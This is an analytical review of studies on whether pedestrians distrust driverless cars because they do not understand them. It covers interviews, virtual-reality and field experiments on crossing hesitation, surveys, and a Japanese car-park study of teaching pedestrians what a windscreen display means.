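Feelings about safety were much more evenly divided than in the polls. Twenty-five participants said they felt unsafe around automated vehicles, or less safe than around human drivers, and 20 said they felt safe or safer. Nineteen mentioned trusting the vehicles, and 19 mentioned distrusting them. Each count includes everyone who raised the subject at least once, so the same person can be counted on both sides, for example by trusting the cars by day and avoiding them at night.

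### What they said they did not know

Half of the participants (26 of 52) mentioned knowing little or nothing about how to communicate with an automated vehicle. One didn't know what effect honking would have on it. Another was unsure whether it could detect turn signals and brake lights. A third had noticed the bubble on the roof but wasn't sure what it was for.

Twenty participants were unsure whether the vehicle had detected them (detection opacity), and eighteen found its next move hard to predict (intent opacity).

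The 26 who didn't know how to communicate are harder to classify, because their uncertainty involves both detection and decision logic. A cyclist who rings her bell at a driverless car wants to know whether its microphones register the sound (detection) and whether the sound changes what the car does (decision logic). This is the closest the interviews come to showing widespread unease about logic, and it concerns only which human signals the software takes into account. A city website could explain that in one sentence without describing the rest of the software.

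Other remarks sound like complaints about the vehicle's logic but, in context, seem to be about what it will do next. One motorcyclist said, "You don't really know what the machine is doing or thinking." The next sentence was about the vehicle having no way to signal to other drivers what it was about to do. "Thinking" here seems to mean intent, as when people say they don't know what a human driver is thinking because they can't tell whether he will turn.

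Knowing an automated vehicle's logic can still help pedestrians work out its intent. In the same interviews, people complained that automated vehicles slow down or stop in places where a human driver wouldn't. A pedestrian who knew the reason, for example that the car leaves extra room beside parked vans, could predict this behavior the next time. She might learn as much by watching a dozen cars pass the same vans.

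### What they wanted the vehicle to tell them

Nordhoff and colleagues also asked what an automated vehicle should communicate to people outside it. None of the participants had direct experience of an external visual interface, so they were describing something they imagined.

| What the vehicle should convey | Participants, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| That it can cooperate, for example by answering gestures or telling people to go ahead | 36 |
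| What it intends to do | 32 |
| That it has detected them | 30 |
| Its status or capabilities, for example through a "student driver" label | 24 |
| Whether a human or the software is driving | 10 |
| How it makes decisions | 8 |

Four times as many people asked about the car's intentions as about its decision process. At first glance, this suggests that pedestrians and other road users mostly want to know what the car will do and whether it has detected them, and that few care how it makes decisions.

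The interview questions explain some of the gap. Interviewers asked participants whether the vehicle had communicated that it had seen them and whether they had relied on eye contact or hand gestures from a driver or operator, but not about how the vehicle makes decisions. Participants were therefore already thinking about detection when they described their ideal vehicle, but had to think of decision logic unprompted. The questions were less likely to prompt comments about intentions, because none was specifically about whether the vehicle had shown what it would do next.

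The setting also favoured short messages, because participants were thinking about lights and screens on the outside of a car, which a pedestrian has perhaps two seconds to read. Even someone who badly wanted to understand the software might not think to look for an explanation there. The figure of 8 therefore reflects how few people want decisions explained on the street, and probably understates how many would like an explanation somewhere else.

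Sixteen participants thought extra signals were unnecessary because the cars already drove so cautiously. At least one participant's trust came instead from a belief about how the cars sense their surroundings. This person told children that an automated vehicle "has 100 eyes, and it never blinks", and felt completely safe at junctions that are dangerous for pedestrians. The description is a reasonable summary of cameras and lidar, but it leaves out the prediction and planning that determine whether the car stops.

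### Confusing one kind of car with another

Some of the unease came from media reports or stories about fatal accidents, rather than from questions about a car's intent, detection or logic. Twenty-eight participants brought up such accounts, mostly involving Tesla's partially automated driving system, which is SAE Level 2 and so requires a human to supervise it throughout. Participants described Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel, and one said that a Tesla with a sleeping driver had hit their car from behind on a freeway.

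A crash like that is weak evidence about a Level 4 taxi built by another company. But Nordhoff and colleagues found that people who mentioned these reports were more likely to regard automated driving as risky. J.D. Power found that some 42% of Americans did not correctly define full automation, so such confusion between systems is plausibly widespread.

Confusion about which vehicles drive themselves could lower people's trust in driverless cars. Clear labelling would reduce this confusion more than an explanation of the software would. But it wouldn't remove all the unease, because a person may reasonably take one company's failures as a warning about the industry.

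### Do those who know less distrust more?

If the popular claim is right, people who mention a lack of knowledge should also tend to mention distrust. Nordhoff and colleagues could check this because they scored each participant 1 for every subject that came up and 0 for every subject that didn't, then calculated rank correlations between the scores.

The researchers report that distrust was associated with finding the vehicle unpredictable and with a lack of communication from it. People who voiced distrust were more likely to be cautious, let the vehicle pass and keep their distance. Trust was strongly linked to reliability. The researchers' discussion of the results does not mention a link between limited knowledge and distrust.

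The lack of a reported link between limited knowledge and distrust is not good evidence that no link exists. Only a fairly strong link would have shown up, because in a sample of 52 a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose that, of the 19 people who voiced distrust, 13 were among the 26 who mentioned limited knowledge and 6 were among the other 26. The correlation would be 0.28, which is just significant. If the split were 12 and 7, the correlation would be 0.20, which is not significant, even though distrust would still be about 70% more common among those who mentioned limited knowledge.

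Some of the links that did appear may also be due to chance. The interviews produced about 80 topics, which form more than 3,000 pairs. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, around 150 of those pairs would be statistically significant at the 5% level even if none of the topics were related.

Such results are hard to interpret. For example, people who had seen automated vehicles stop for road users were, surprisingly, more likely to express distrust. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that the stopping may have been unexpected and confusing. It could also be that people who already distrusted the vehicles waited at the kerb for them to stop, and so saw more stops.

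The scores are somewhat uncertain because the team used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, as a second coder and did not calculate how well the coders agreed. A score of 0 means only that a subject didn't come up, so a participant who has no idea how the cars work and isn't interested enough to mention it would score 0 for lack of knowledge.

### Interviews in China and Pittsburgh

Zhou and colleagues used a different method, virtual-reality interviews with 36 people in China, and found similar results. Their coding was better supported, because an outside researcher recoded four of the transcripts and agreed closely with the original coder (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

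In *Examining pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust*, 34 of the 36 participants said that aggressive driving would reduce their trust or cause distrust. In the study's virtual street, the aggressive car braked from 50 km/h at about 6.1 m/s² and stopped 1.5 m before the crosswalk, while the defensive car braked from 40 km/h at about 3 m/s² and stopped 4.5 m before it. Both cars gave way, and nothing in either scene explained how they decided to. Participants took the difference in driving as a sign of how much the car cared about their safety.

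Twenty-six participants judged a car's reliability by its brand. One reasoned that a reputable manufacturer would protect its name by launching only reliable vehicles. Zhou and colleagues conclude that pedestrians rely heavily on brands and prior knowledge because they can learn so little about a car's reliability from a brief encounter. Twenty-three participants expected the cars to cope less well in complicated traffic or bad weather, a sensible belief that they held without technical knowledge.

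Every vehicle in the virtual scenes stopped, so the participants never had to explain a failure, which is when a lack of understanding might hurt trust most. In the American interviews, 27 participants described vehicles that got stuck, and 8 described vehicles that kept going and hit or nearly hit someone.

Reig and colleagues studied pedestrians' views of automated vehicles in Pittsburgh in 2018. Zhou and colleagues cite that work when they argue that many pedestrians don't know enough to reach an appropriate level of trust, especially while the vehicles are new. These pedestrians could trust the vehicles too much as well as too little, so the argument only partly supports the popular claim that people distrust automated vehicles they don't understand.

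### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

We could not conclude that pedestrians distrust driverless cars because they do not understand them, even if every poll had offered the answer "I do not understand how it decides" and most people had chosen it.

People are often wrong about what influenced them. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Although 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left, none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Pedestrians who say they feel uneasy around a driverless car because they can't tell how it decides may also be giving an explanation that sounds sensible but isn't the real cause.

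In the American interviews, 31 of the 52 participants said they made eye contact with human drivers, and several said its absence made them feel unsafe around automated vehicles. But AlAdawy and colleagues found that people looking at photographs mostly couldn't see where a driver was looking from 15 m away, so the participants may miss a reassurance they seldom had at that distance. Nine of the interview participants said they also made eye contact with automated vehicles, in some cases with nobody inside, and one attributed the habit to "probably the way I'm programmed".

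Asking only uneasy people for their reasons also can't show whether not understanding the cars makes them uneasy. Suppose that 60 of 100 pedestrians feel unsafe near driverless cars, and 57 of those 60 say truthfully that they don't know how the cars decide what to do. If 38 of the 40 who feel safe don't know either, the proportion is 95% in both groups, so not knowing doesn't explain why one group feels unsafe and the other doesn't. Real figures could well look like this, since hardly any pedestrian knows.

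People's attitudes toward driverless cars may also affect how much they notice or mention not understanding them. A taxi driver who resents the cars because they threaten his income has a motive to dwell on how hard they are to understand, while an admirer may never notice that he couldn't explain them. One American participant said that the root of the problem was people "distrusting or not understanding" automated vehicles. This participant, who told the story about 100 eyes, felt entirely safe, so the remark was a theory about other people. Many who repeat the popular claim may also be theorizing about others.

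Stated reasons are better evidence of what people notice and want than of what would make them trust a car. When 30 of 52 participants ask for a sign that the car has detected them, that is direct evidence that they want one, even if it would not make them trust the car. As evidence, people's reports of their own behaviour fall somewhere in between. Nineteen participants said they were more cautious or hesitant around automated vehicles and 17 said they let them pass first, while 10 mentioned people taking advantage of the cars, for instance by stepping out to make them stop. Someone who remembers waiting for a driverless car may have waited just as long for a car with a driver. Finding out would require timing pedestrians' waits for two cars that move in exactly the same way, one with a driver and one without.

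## Do pedestrians hesitate longer when no one is driving?

Several experiments have roughly compared how pedestrians respond to cars with and without a driver, and most found little or no difference in when people cross. People often say they feel less safe in front of a car without a driver, but whether and when they step out depends far more on how the car moves. The experiments were small and many participants were students, so they can rule out a large effect of the missing driver more easily than a small one.

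### What counts as hesitation

The most direct measure of hesitation is the start time. In *Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?*, Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (2021) had people stand at a virtual kerb and cross between two passing cars if they felt safe. They measured start time from when the first car had cleared the way to when the participant's head tilted forward and down, as people's heads do when they set off.

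A late start can be a sign of caution or of boldness. A woman who starts half a second into a 5.5-second gap has 5 seconds to cross before the next car arrives. If she starts after a full second, she has hesitated longer but has only 4.5 seconds left. Researchers therefore also measure the safety margin, the time between the pedestrian reaching the far side and the car passing behind her.

Other studies measure which gaps in traffic people accept. The critical gap is the shortest one in which a person would still try to cross, so a longer critical gap means more caution. Total waiting time is harder to interpret because it also depends on the traffic and any signal. Eye-trackers record how much of the time people watch the approaching car, but people may stare at a driverless car because they are wary of it or because they have never seen one.

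In some experiments, pedestrians also hold down a button for as long as they would feel safe to cross while a car approaches. This shows when they lose confidence without putting them in the car's path. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler version, in which people watching a video pressed a button at the last moment they felt safe to cross. However, because pressing a button carries no risk, people may press it when they would not have stepped out.

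### Headsets, hidden drivers and real streets

In virtual reality, researchers can make two cars move identically and change only whether someone sits in the driving seat. But nobody can get hurt, and the programmers decide how visible the driver is. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues removed the cars' windows so that reflections would not hide the driver. Even then, participants could not tell that someone was in the car until it was, on average, within 34 m.

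In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person drives a real car that participants believe is driving itself. The driver can't repeat an approach exactly and may not drive as the software would. Ethics committees may also forbid participants from stepping onto the road.

Pedestrians filmed at the roadside don't know they are in a study, and a misjudgement could injure them, so their behaviour is more realistic than in any other type of study. However, researchers can't choose who walks past, and they learn what pedestrians believed about the car only from those who stop to answer questions.

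The numbers from these methods are not interchangeable. In *Comparison of methods* (2020), people's speed and accuracy in recognising what an automated vehicle was going to do differed between four study set-ups. It makes sense to compare start times within one headset experiment, but not to compare them with times from a street.

### Crossing with and without a driver

The virtual-reality experiment by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues provides the cleanest comparison. Twenty people aged 18 to 33 each faced up to 108 approaches by a car travelling at 30 km/h. The driver looked ahead, looked at his phone or was absent. The gap in front of the car was 3.5 or 5.5 seconds, and the car gave way in half of the approaches. The researchers had already reported the experiment's averages in a 2019 conference paper, *Interactions with Automated Vehicles*.

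| | Attentive driver | Distracted driver | No driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches in which people crossed | 85% | 86% | 85% |
| The same, when the car did not give way | 70% | 71% | 70% |
| Average start time | 0.88 s | 0.87 s | 0.82 s |
| Feeling of safety, out of 7 | 5.69 | 3.02 | 3.98 |
| Confidence in being able to cross, out of 7 | 5.61 | 4.55 | 5.03 |

If anything, pedestrians started crossing slightly sooner when the driver's seat was empty. After adjusting for the gap and other factors, Nuñez Velasco and colleagues estimated that they started 0.04 seconds sooner than with an attentive driver. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 seconds sooner to 0.02 seconds later, so a long extra hesitation is unlikely.

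The car's timing and motion mattered far more than whether anyone was driving. When the car gave way, people started about 3.1 seconds later in the short gap than in the long one, mostly because they waited for the car to stop. When it didn't give way, the odds of crossing in the short gap were about a twelfth of those in the long gap. The odds of crossing in front of an empty car were 1.24 times those for a car with an attentive driver, but the difference was not statistically significant.

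Participants had many chances to learn that the cars behaved alike whoever was in them, which could have reduced any initial hesitation. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by showing each of their 20 scenarios only once. Their 24 participants stood beside a closed road while a real car approached. In most scenarios, the passenger drove with a joystick while a fake driver sat at the wheel, for example reading a newspaper, or paying no attention in a car with "self-driving" signs. Neither critical gaps nor self-reported stress differed significantly between these versions and an ordinary car.

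This null result is weaker than the one from virtual reality. *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, 2017), a thesis on the same experiment, gives critical gaps between 5.74 and 6.44 seconds. A real difference of 0.7 seconds would matter to someone deciding whether to cross, but an experiment with 24 people can easily miss a difference of about that size. To be significant at the 5% level, the average difference between two versions of the car has to reach about 0.42 standard deviations of the difference across people. If that standard deviation were 1 second, the experiment would usually miss a true effect of 0.3 seconds.

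Only about half of the participants thought the car was driving itself at least some of the time, which would dilute any effect on those who did. Participants also knew from the start that they would not cross, because the ethics committee did not let them step onto the road. Someone always sat in the driver's seat, so the experiment did not directly test reactions to an empty one.

In *Pedestrian road-crossing willingness as a function of vehicle automation* (Dey, Martens and colleagues, 2019), presenting a car as automated also made no significant difference to people's willingness to cross, at any distance from 45 m down to 1.5 m. The 60 participants watched videos of a BMW 3 and a Renault Twizy, a tiny and rather futuristic electric car, each presented as either human-driven or automated. Whether the car was slowing down made a large difference. When its motion didn't make clear what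 it would do next, people were less confident about crossing in front of the Twizy than the BMW, whether or not it was presented as automated.

Not every study finds an effect, and those that do find effects in opposite directions. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues cite an experiment by Lundgren in which people were less willing to cross in front of a seemingly driverless car. Ye and colleagues cite a survey by Zhao in which 493 Australians saw less risk in crossing in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones. Averages can hide differences in behaviour as well as in trust if some people hold back from a driverless car while others step out sooner because they expect it to stop.

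### A seemingly driverless car among real pedestrians

The best-known field study, *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), took place on the Stanford campus. The researchers disguised a driver as a car seat and fitted the car with sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". They filmed 67 people, 49 at a crosswalk at the exit of a car park and 18 at a traffic circle, where they mainly watched cyclists. The disguise worked well. Of the 30 people who gave interviews, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver and 26 thought it was driving itself.

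Most people walked in front of the car, apparently as normal, and two walked around it. If both were among the 49 people at the crosswalk, they made up 4% of that group (95% confidence interval about 0.5% to 14%). Pedestrians had right of way there and cars had to stop, so people would normally have walked on anyway.

Both people who walked around the car did so on the second day, when the hidden driver approached faster and stopped later. He also briefly moved forward again just as people were about to cross. Some pedestrians then slowed down or stopped, and looked repeatedly for a driver. One said they waited to see what the car would do, started to cross, and stopped again when it seemed about to move. A visible driver who did the same would probably make people hesitate too.

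Rothenbücher and colleagues did not film an ordinary car for comparison in *Ghost Driver*, so the study can't support the claim that pedestrians treat a car without a visible driver like any other. Later papers, including the one by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, still cite it as evidence for that claim. The study also did not time anyone's hesitation. Seven researchers watched the videos together and judged from pedestrians' paths whether the pedestrians were crossing normally.

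*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), a later field study in the Netherlands, observed 130 people and found that they behaved differently around a car with a hidden driver than around an ordinary car. Groups looked at the car with the hidden driver for longer than individuals did, but looked at the ordinary car for less time. Friends may well have been pointing out the apparently empty seat to each other, so a longer look is not good evidence of fear.

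Researchers still use hidden drivers. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), for example, used one in a field study of a seemingly driverless car with human-like displays. Working robotaxis now make it possible to study pedestrians without this disguise. Researchers could film a crossing that both robotaxis and ordinary cars use, and compare how long people wait when the vehicles approach with the same speed, distance and braking. The approaches would have to match because a robotaxi might shorten the wait just by braking earlier. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the robotaxis of 2025 and 2026.

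### Feeling less safe and crossing anyway

The missing driver affected people's feelings more than their behaviour. In virtual reality, participants rated their safety 1.7 points lower with no driver than with an attentive one, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. Most participants in Rodríguez Palmeiro's thesis also said they felt less safe and more doubtful than with a traditional vehicle, though critical gaps did not differ significantly.

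Part of the explanation may be that people often decide before they can see who is driving. At 30 km/h, a car 5.5 seconds away is about 46 m off, and participants typically couldn't make out a driver until the car was 34 m away. At the shorter gap of 3.5 seconds, the car is only 29 m away, so most participants could have seen from the start whether someone was driving, but the driver's absence made no measurable difference there either.

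The way researchers collected the ratings may explain more. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues waited until after all the crossings, then showed participants pictures of the three versions and asked how risky it would be to cross in each case. A pedestrian at the kerb is watching the car, but someone comparing a picture of an empty seat with one of a watchful driver is bound to think about the driver, and may guess what the researchers expect.

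One result from the same experiment does suggest that automation slows people down. The 12 of 20 participants who believed they were dealing with automated vehicles started crossing 0.24 seconds later than the other eight and took about half a second longer to walk across. Their average trust in automated vehicles (4.0 out of 7) was not significantly different from that of the others (4.3), so distrust is not an obvious explanation.

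The 0.24-second difference between the groups is much less certain than the paper implies. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues report a standard error of 0.01 seconds. With groups of twelve and eight people, an error that small would require individuals' typical start times to vary by only about 0.02 seconds, which is implausible. The conference paper marks the term for differences between participants as redundant, so the model probably treated 1,776 crossings by 20 people as nearly independent. Two groups this small could easily differ by 0.24 seconds by chance.

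The paper is also inconsistent about how often the twelve believers crossed. According to the text, they crossed more often than the others, but the table gives an odds ratio of 0.58, which means they crossed less often.

### How the car drives

If how a car drives matters more to pedestrians than the absence of a driver, their trust should vary between driverless cars that drive differently. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* tested this with 30 people, 28 of them students. They wore a headset and walked on a treadmill to carry balls across a virtual two-lane street, a task that hid the fact that the researchers were studying how they crossed. All the cars were driverless and approached at 56 km/h. Each participant experienced three driving styles, with and without a traffic light.

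| | Defensive | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the car reacts | 50 m | 30 m | 10 m |
| Response to someone waiting to cross | Slows to 14 km/h | Slows to 25 km/h | Keeps its speed |
| Distance from the pedestrian once stopped | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| Perceived aggression, from 1 to 7 | 2.67 | 3.44 | 4.24 |
| Share of time people looked at approaching cars | 25% | 18% | 13% |

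The aggressive driving style was somewhat exaggerated. Stopping within 9 m from 56 km/h would require braking at about 13.5 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. The cars always stopped for anyone in their lane, but the researchers did not tell participants that they would.

Participants trusted the cars less when they found them aggressive, and more when there was a traffic light. The light also weakened the link between aggression and trust. The researchers suggest that people expect a driverless car to obey a red light however it drives. If so, the light made up for unsettling driving by giving people another way to predict whether the car would stop. Participants learned nothing from the light or the driving about how the software made its decisions.

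The evidence on driving style is indirect because the main analysis used participants' own ratings of how aggressive the cars were, rather than the style the researchers had assigned. Trust had a correlation of −0.47 with these ratings but only −0.08 with the assigned style. Participants who already distrusted driverless cars may have rated the same approach as more aggressive, which would make the ratings partly a result of distrust. The effect of the light is easier to trust, because participants' opinions could not affect whether there was one.

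Where people rated their trust higher, they crossed closer to the cars, spent more time jaywalking, and tended to watch the cars less while crossing. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they also waited longer. The researchers suggest that people who trusted the cars felt less hurried. But trust was higher where there was a light, so people may have been waiting for the light to change.

The looking times also suggest that watching a car is not a reliable sign of distrust. Participants looked longest at the defensive cars, which they considered the least aggressive. These cars slowed down early, so they probably stayed in view longer.

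### Perceived risk and the choice of gap

Ye and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample, 603 people in China, about understanding as well as trust. Participants watched a video from the kerb of a single-lane road as a line of nine automated trucks drove past at 20 km/h. The trucks never gave way, and the gaps between them grew from 2 to 9 seconds. On average, people accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds, and about 10% accepted one of 3 seconds or less. Because each gap was longer than the last, participants who were slow to decide would have looked cautious.

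Perceived risk predicted the accepted gap fairly well, with a standardised effect of 0.49. Trust in the trucks had no direct effect (−0.02) and was related to the gap only through perceived risk. People who trusted the trucks more saw slightly less risk, and those who saw less risk accepted shorter gaps. But Ye and colleagues asked about risk after participants had chosen their gap, so someone who had let five trucks go by may have called the crossing risky because of the long wait.

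People who said they understood automated driving technology better also trusted automated trucks more. The direct effect was 0.37, and a further 0.27 ran through trust in automated driving generally, for a total of 0.64. The effect of trust on perceived risk was −0.17, and that of perceived risk on the accepted gap was 0.49. Multiplying these three effects gives a rough estimate of −0.05, so someone whose understanding was one standard deviation above average would accept a gap only about 0.05 standard deviations shorter.

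This is consistent with the popular claim, but the effect is tiny and may not be causal. Participants rated their own understanding, so enthusiasm for the technology may explain the link, as it may in the German questionnaire. The sample was also unusual, as three quarters were men and 40% had worked in transport. The study included no human-driven trucks for comparison, so it can't show whether automation itself made people wait.

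### What else goes with the driver

Pedestrians could hesitate longer in front of an empty driving seat without distrusting the car's decision logic. No driver is there to glance at them or to take the blame for a collision, and in most places an empty seat is an unfamiliar sight. Any of these could make a person wary even if she knew exactly how the software worked.

Participants rated their safety at 3.02 when the driver was looking at his phone and 3.98 when nobody was in the car, though Nuñez Velasco and colleagues report that the two ratings did not differ significantly. People are familiar with how other people make decisions, so unfamiliar decision-making can't explain the distracted driver's low score. The obvious explanation is that he might not have seen the pedestrian. An empty seat raises the same doubt about detection, which could also explain its low score.

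Having no driver to blame doesn't always make pedestrians think worse of the car. One pedestrian at Stanford, annoyed that the car had crept forward, said a human driver would have provoked "a really negative reaction", but was more forgiving of an interesting new machine. Another thought crossing was riskier with nobody at the wheel, but added that "there are no human errors, there are just car sensors". This person had reasons both to doubt and to trust the car, and a comparison of cars with and without drivers would record only the net effect of the two.

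Dey and colleagues came somewhat closer to isolating the effect of the car's decision logic by varying whether people thought a human or software was driving. They found no significant effect on willingness to cross, but labeling a car "automated" changes more than how people think it makes decisions. An automated car is also less familiar, and it is less clear who would answer for its mistakes. To test the effect of the logic alone, researchers would have to leave the driving seat empty throughout, keep the car's motion the same, and vary only what pedestrians know about how the software decides.

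## Do pedestrians trust the vehicle more when they know how it works?

People who say they understand automated vehicles tend to trust them more, but it is unclear whether understanding causes the trust. Most surveys measure whether people feel well informed or expect to be able to tell what a car will do. In experiments, explaining a signal or describing how well the cars perform has changed how safe people felt and what they expected of the car. But nobody seems to have compared trust between pedestrians who were taught how the software makes decisions and pedestrians who were not.

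### Expecting to be able to read the car

Motamedi and colleagues asked 212 people, mostly in the United States and about 29 years old on average, about crossing the road in front of a Level 5 vehicle. They wanted to know how much the intention to cross depended on perceived safety, trust, compatibility with existing traffic, and understanding. In their model, these factors affect intention through people's attitude to such vehicles, their sense of control over the crossing, and how much other pedestrians' behavior influences them.

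Understanding had a standardised effect of 0.203 on the sense of control and 0.110 on attitude. Control and attitude in turn had effects of 0.242 and 0.647 on the intention to cross. Multiplying the effects along each route and adding the results gives a rough total:

- Understanding: 0.203 × 0.242 + 0.110 × 0.647 ≈ 0.12
- Perceived safety: 0.359 × 0.242 + 0.542 × 0.647 ≈ 0.44

Someone whose understanding was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.12 standard deviations higher on intention to cross. Someone whose perceived safety was one standard deviation above average would score 0.44 standard deviations higher. These totals exclude the path through other pedestrians' behaviour, where neither understanding nor perceived safety had a significant effect.

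Understanding the vehicle seems to affect the intention to cross much less than feeling safe does. But these figures don't test whether understanding raises trust, because the model has no path from understanding to trust or to perceived safety. If people cross because understanding a car led them to trust it, that effect appears under trust. The 0.12 is only what understanding adds among people who trust the vehicle equally, feel equally safe and think it fits equally well into traffic. Without those adjustments, understanding correlated at 0.77 with the intention to cross.

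The answers about understanding are also hard to separate from the others, because they correlate at 0.79 with trust and 0.81 with perceived safety. Researchers often check for this with the Fornell–Larcker criterion, which requires a factor to be tied more closely to its own questions than to other factors. The square root of the average share of variance that the factor explains in its own questions should exceed its correlation with any other factor. For understanding, this is √0.617 ≈ 0.785, slightly below its correlations with trust, safety and attitude. Motamedi and colleagues report that their model met the criterion, but on these figures it did not. Respondents may have been expressing one general opinion of driverless cars in answer to differently worded questions.

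In this survey, Motamedi and colleagues define "understanding" as how well people believe they could interact with the vehicle and understand its intentions, and whether they think it could communicate with other pedestrians. This definition also has little to do with how the vehicle makes decisions, so a person who knows nothing about the software could score highly by expecting the car to brake early and signal clearly.

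The researchers did ask respondents to rate their knowledge of the technology in Level 5 vehicles, which comes closer to decision logic. The ratings averaged 2.16 out of 5, but the model doesn't include them. Everyone also watched a two-minute introduction to Level 5 vehicles before answering the main questions, so there was no uninformed group for comparison.

### Feeling informed and being informed

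Pittsburgh's transport department did ask about familiarity with the technology when it surveyed more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists in 2021. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, reanalysed the answers. Among car owners, who made up most of the sample, people who felt more familiar with the technology also considered automated vehicles safer:

| Familiarity with the technology | Car owners | Average safety rating, out of 5 |
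|---|---|---|
| Not familiar at all | 66 | 2.83 |
| Somewhat familiar | 284 | 3.55 |
| Mostly familiar | 237 | 3.94 |
| Extremely familiar | 153 | 4.02 |

Most of the rise in ratings is at the low end of the familiarity scale. People who were somewhat familiar with the technology rated the vehicles 0.72 points higher than those who were not familiar at all, but the difference between "mostly" and "extremely" familiar was only 0.08. If understanding the software in detail made people feel safer, the difference between those top two levels should have been larger. A little familiarity may be enough to stop the vehicles from seeming strange, or people who dislike them may avoid learning about them.

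Age could explain part of the pattern too. Bedekar reports that younger people were more familiar with the technology and thought the vehicles were safer, and the averages in the table do not adjust for age. Only 44 people without a car answered both questions, too few to show whether the pattern holds for them. The eight who called themselves extremely familiar gave an average rating of 4.38, while the other three familiarity groups averaged between 3.00 and 3.18.

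Feeling informed also does not make everyone confident that the vehicles are safe. The 153 car owners who felt extremely familiar with the technology gave an average rating of 4.02 out of 5, so at least 38 of them must have given less than 5.

All these figures depend on people's ratings of their own knowledge, which tend to be too high, as Rozenblit and Keil found with zips and locks. A test of factual knowledge would ask questions with right and wrong answers, for example:

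- Can a car with lidar detect a pedestrian who is standing in the dark, outside the beam of its headlights?
- Does a pedestrian have to look at the car for it to detect her?
- Once the car has started to brake for someone, can its software still change the plan?

The answers are yes, no and yes. None of the surveys described here included such a test. The closest is J.D. Power's question about what full automation means, which doesn't cover how a car decides to brake.

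A factual test would also identify people whose trust depends on a mistake. Suppose a man trusts a driverless car because he believes it physically cannot move while anyone is standing in front of it. In a survey that asked him to rate his own understanding, he would rate it highly, which would strengthen the link between understanding and trust. A factual test would show that he trusts the car without understanding it.

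Researchers sometimes recommend education without having tested it. Bedekar suggests that educating people about automated vehicles and their advantages may improve trust, but the Pittsburgh survey only asked people how familiar they felt with the technology and didn't test the effect of teaching them about it. *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) cites qualitative research in which trust depended on prior knowledge of automated vehicles. This doesn't show whether people trusted the vehicles because of what they knew or read about them because they already liked them.

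### A lesson in a car park

Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, tested whether information changes trust by giving it to people who lacked it. They ran the study in a closed-off part of an underground car park at Toyota Stadium in Japan, and had published some of the results with a colleague in 2021.

The 32 participants, aged 23 to 68, imagined that they had parked at a shopping centre and were walking to the lift. Each crossed in front of a Toyota Prius 20 times. The real driver sat on the left behind mirror film. The seat on the right, where drivers normally sit in Japan, was either empty or occupied by a person pretending to drive. The car never went faster than 8 km/h, and it stopped every time.

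Everyone went through the same four situations in the same order, with five crossings in each:

1. The pretend driver stopped and waved them across.
2. The driving seat was empty, and the car gave no signal beyond stopping.
3. The seat was empty, and once the car had stopped, a display behind the windscreen showed "ugokimasen", Japanese for "not moving".
4. The car behaved in the same way, but participants had now had a lesson about the display.

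Liu and Hirayama chose the message partly because it is ambiguous in Japanese. A pedestrian might think the car had broken down and needed help.

The lesson began with a document that explained the car's display. The message appears when the car has detected a pedestrian and stopped, and it means that the car is not moving. After the pedestrian has crossed, the display blinks twice to show that the car is about to leave, then goes off before the car drives away. Participants also watched a demonstration and could ask questions. The researchers confirmed that participants understood before starting the last five crossings.

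This taught people what a signal meant and that it depended on detection, but not how the car recognises a person or predicts where she will walk. Before the first crossing, the researchers had also told participants that the driverless car used sensors to detect pedestrians, roads and stop lines, and that once it had stopped, it would leave or wait depending on whether a pedestrian was there. Since everyone heard this rough account of the decision logic, the experiment can't show whether it affected trust.

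After each crossing, participants answered six questions on a five-point scale. The table shows how much their ratings improved, in standard deviations, when the researchers added the display and then the lesson.

| | Adding the display | Adding the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to understand what the car intended | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Easier to predict what it would do | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Less sense of danger | 0.56 | 0.33 |
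| More trust in the car | 0.69 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| More relief while crossing | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Less hesitation | 0.65 | 0.16 (not significant) |

The lesson made the car easier to understand and predict, and people felt safer crossing in front of it, but neither their trust nor their hesitation changed significantly. Hesitation was already at about the level people reported with a human driver before the lesson, although the paper's abstract says it improved to that level. After the lesson, none of the six ratings differed significantly from those for the car with a driver, but 32 people are too few to show that the ratings were equal.

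Trust had fallen by about one standard deviation when the driver and his wave were removed, so it had plenty of room to recover. Most of the recovery came when the display was added, before anyone had explained it. The test statistics imply that only about ten of the 32 participants changed their trust rating after the lesson. Some of the others may already have given the highest rating. The display also came on only when the car had stopped, and crossing in front of a stopped car takes much less trust than stepping out while it is still approaching.

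The fixed order makes the improvements hard to interpret. By the time of the lesson, participants had seen the car stop for them 15 times, including ten with nobody in the driving seat. They may have found the car more predictable at the end because they had got used to it, and there was no comparison group that kept crossing without a lesson. Practice should have raised trust too, so it is more striking that trust did not clearly rise even after the lesson.

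People also walked about 5% more slowly after the lesson. Liu and Hirayama suggest that they felt relaxed because they knew the car would wait. Participants might also have been tired by then, or have slowed down to watch for the blinking they had just learned about.

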